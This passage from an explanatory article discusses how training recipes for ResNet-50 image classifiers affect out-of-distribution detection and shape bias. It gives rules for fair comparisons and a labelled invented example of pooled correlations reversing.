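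Behaviour differs both between training groups and within them. In the adversarial series, AUROC falls from about 89% without perturbations to about 71% at the largest ℓ∞ budget. Among the augmentation networks, it is about 90% for AugMix and 80% for CutMix, although their ImageNet accuracies differ by only about one point, so the "augmentation" label doesn't predict how a network behaves. Krumpl and colleagues found that Mixup, CutMix and the newer torchvision recipe compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest class scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

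The best detector for unfamiliar images also depends on the training recipe. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone, while the type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. Several leading detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, probably because their designers developed them on it. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, lost less than two points on average with other recipes.

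Some detectors of unfamiliar images may partly be detecting the network's classification errors. The simplest detector treats a low top class probability as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 91% when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but 68% when it had misclassified them. GRAM's AUROC was 90% in both cases.

Krumpl and colleagues adapted their collection from the 48 ResNet-50s of Gavrikov and Keuper, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about training recipes.

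### Rules for a fair comparison

These studies suggest five rules for anyone who wants to attribute a difference between networks to their training:

- Keep the architecture fixed. Gavrikov and Keuper exclude even networks with a different activation function, the simple operation applied to each unit's output, because such a change can greatly affect performance. The cost is that the result may not carry over to other architectures.
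- Prepare every image in the same way, on the same system. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that even the software that decompresses JPEG files can affect a score.
- Match the training data, unless data is the subject of the comparison. Extra images may include the very conditions that the test treats as unfamiliar.
- Train several copies with different random seeds. Accuracy hardly varies between seeds, but Ritter and colleagues found that the strength of a network's shape preference can vary greatly. A comparison with one network per recipe can mistake a difference between two runs for a difference between two recipes.
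- Report results within each training group as well as for all networks together.

Pooling can reverse a correlation. The six networks in this table are invented, but the pattern could easily occur.

| Training | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 20% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 30% | 47% |
| Augmentation | 40% | 49% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 33% |
| Adversarial | 60% | 35% |
| Adversarial | 70% | 37% |

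Within each group, accuracy rises with shape bias (rank correlation 1). Across all six networks, the correlation is −0.54, because the adversarially trained networks have more shape bias and, for other reasons, lower accuracy. Pooling can also produce a correlation even when neither group has one. If every augmentation network had 47% accuracy and every adversarially trained network had 35%, the pooled correlation between shape bias and accuracy would be −0.88.

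The critical band is the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. Gavrikov and Keuper describe earlier results in which adversarially trained networks with a wider band were more resistant to attack, while the opposite was true of the other networks. A single correlation across all the networks would therefore depend largely on how many of each kind the researchers included.
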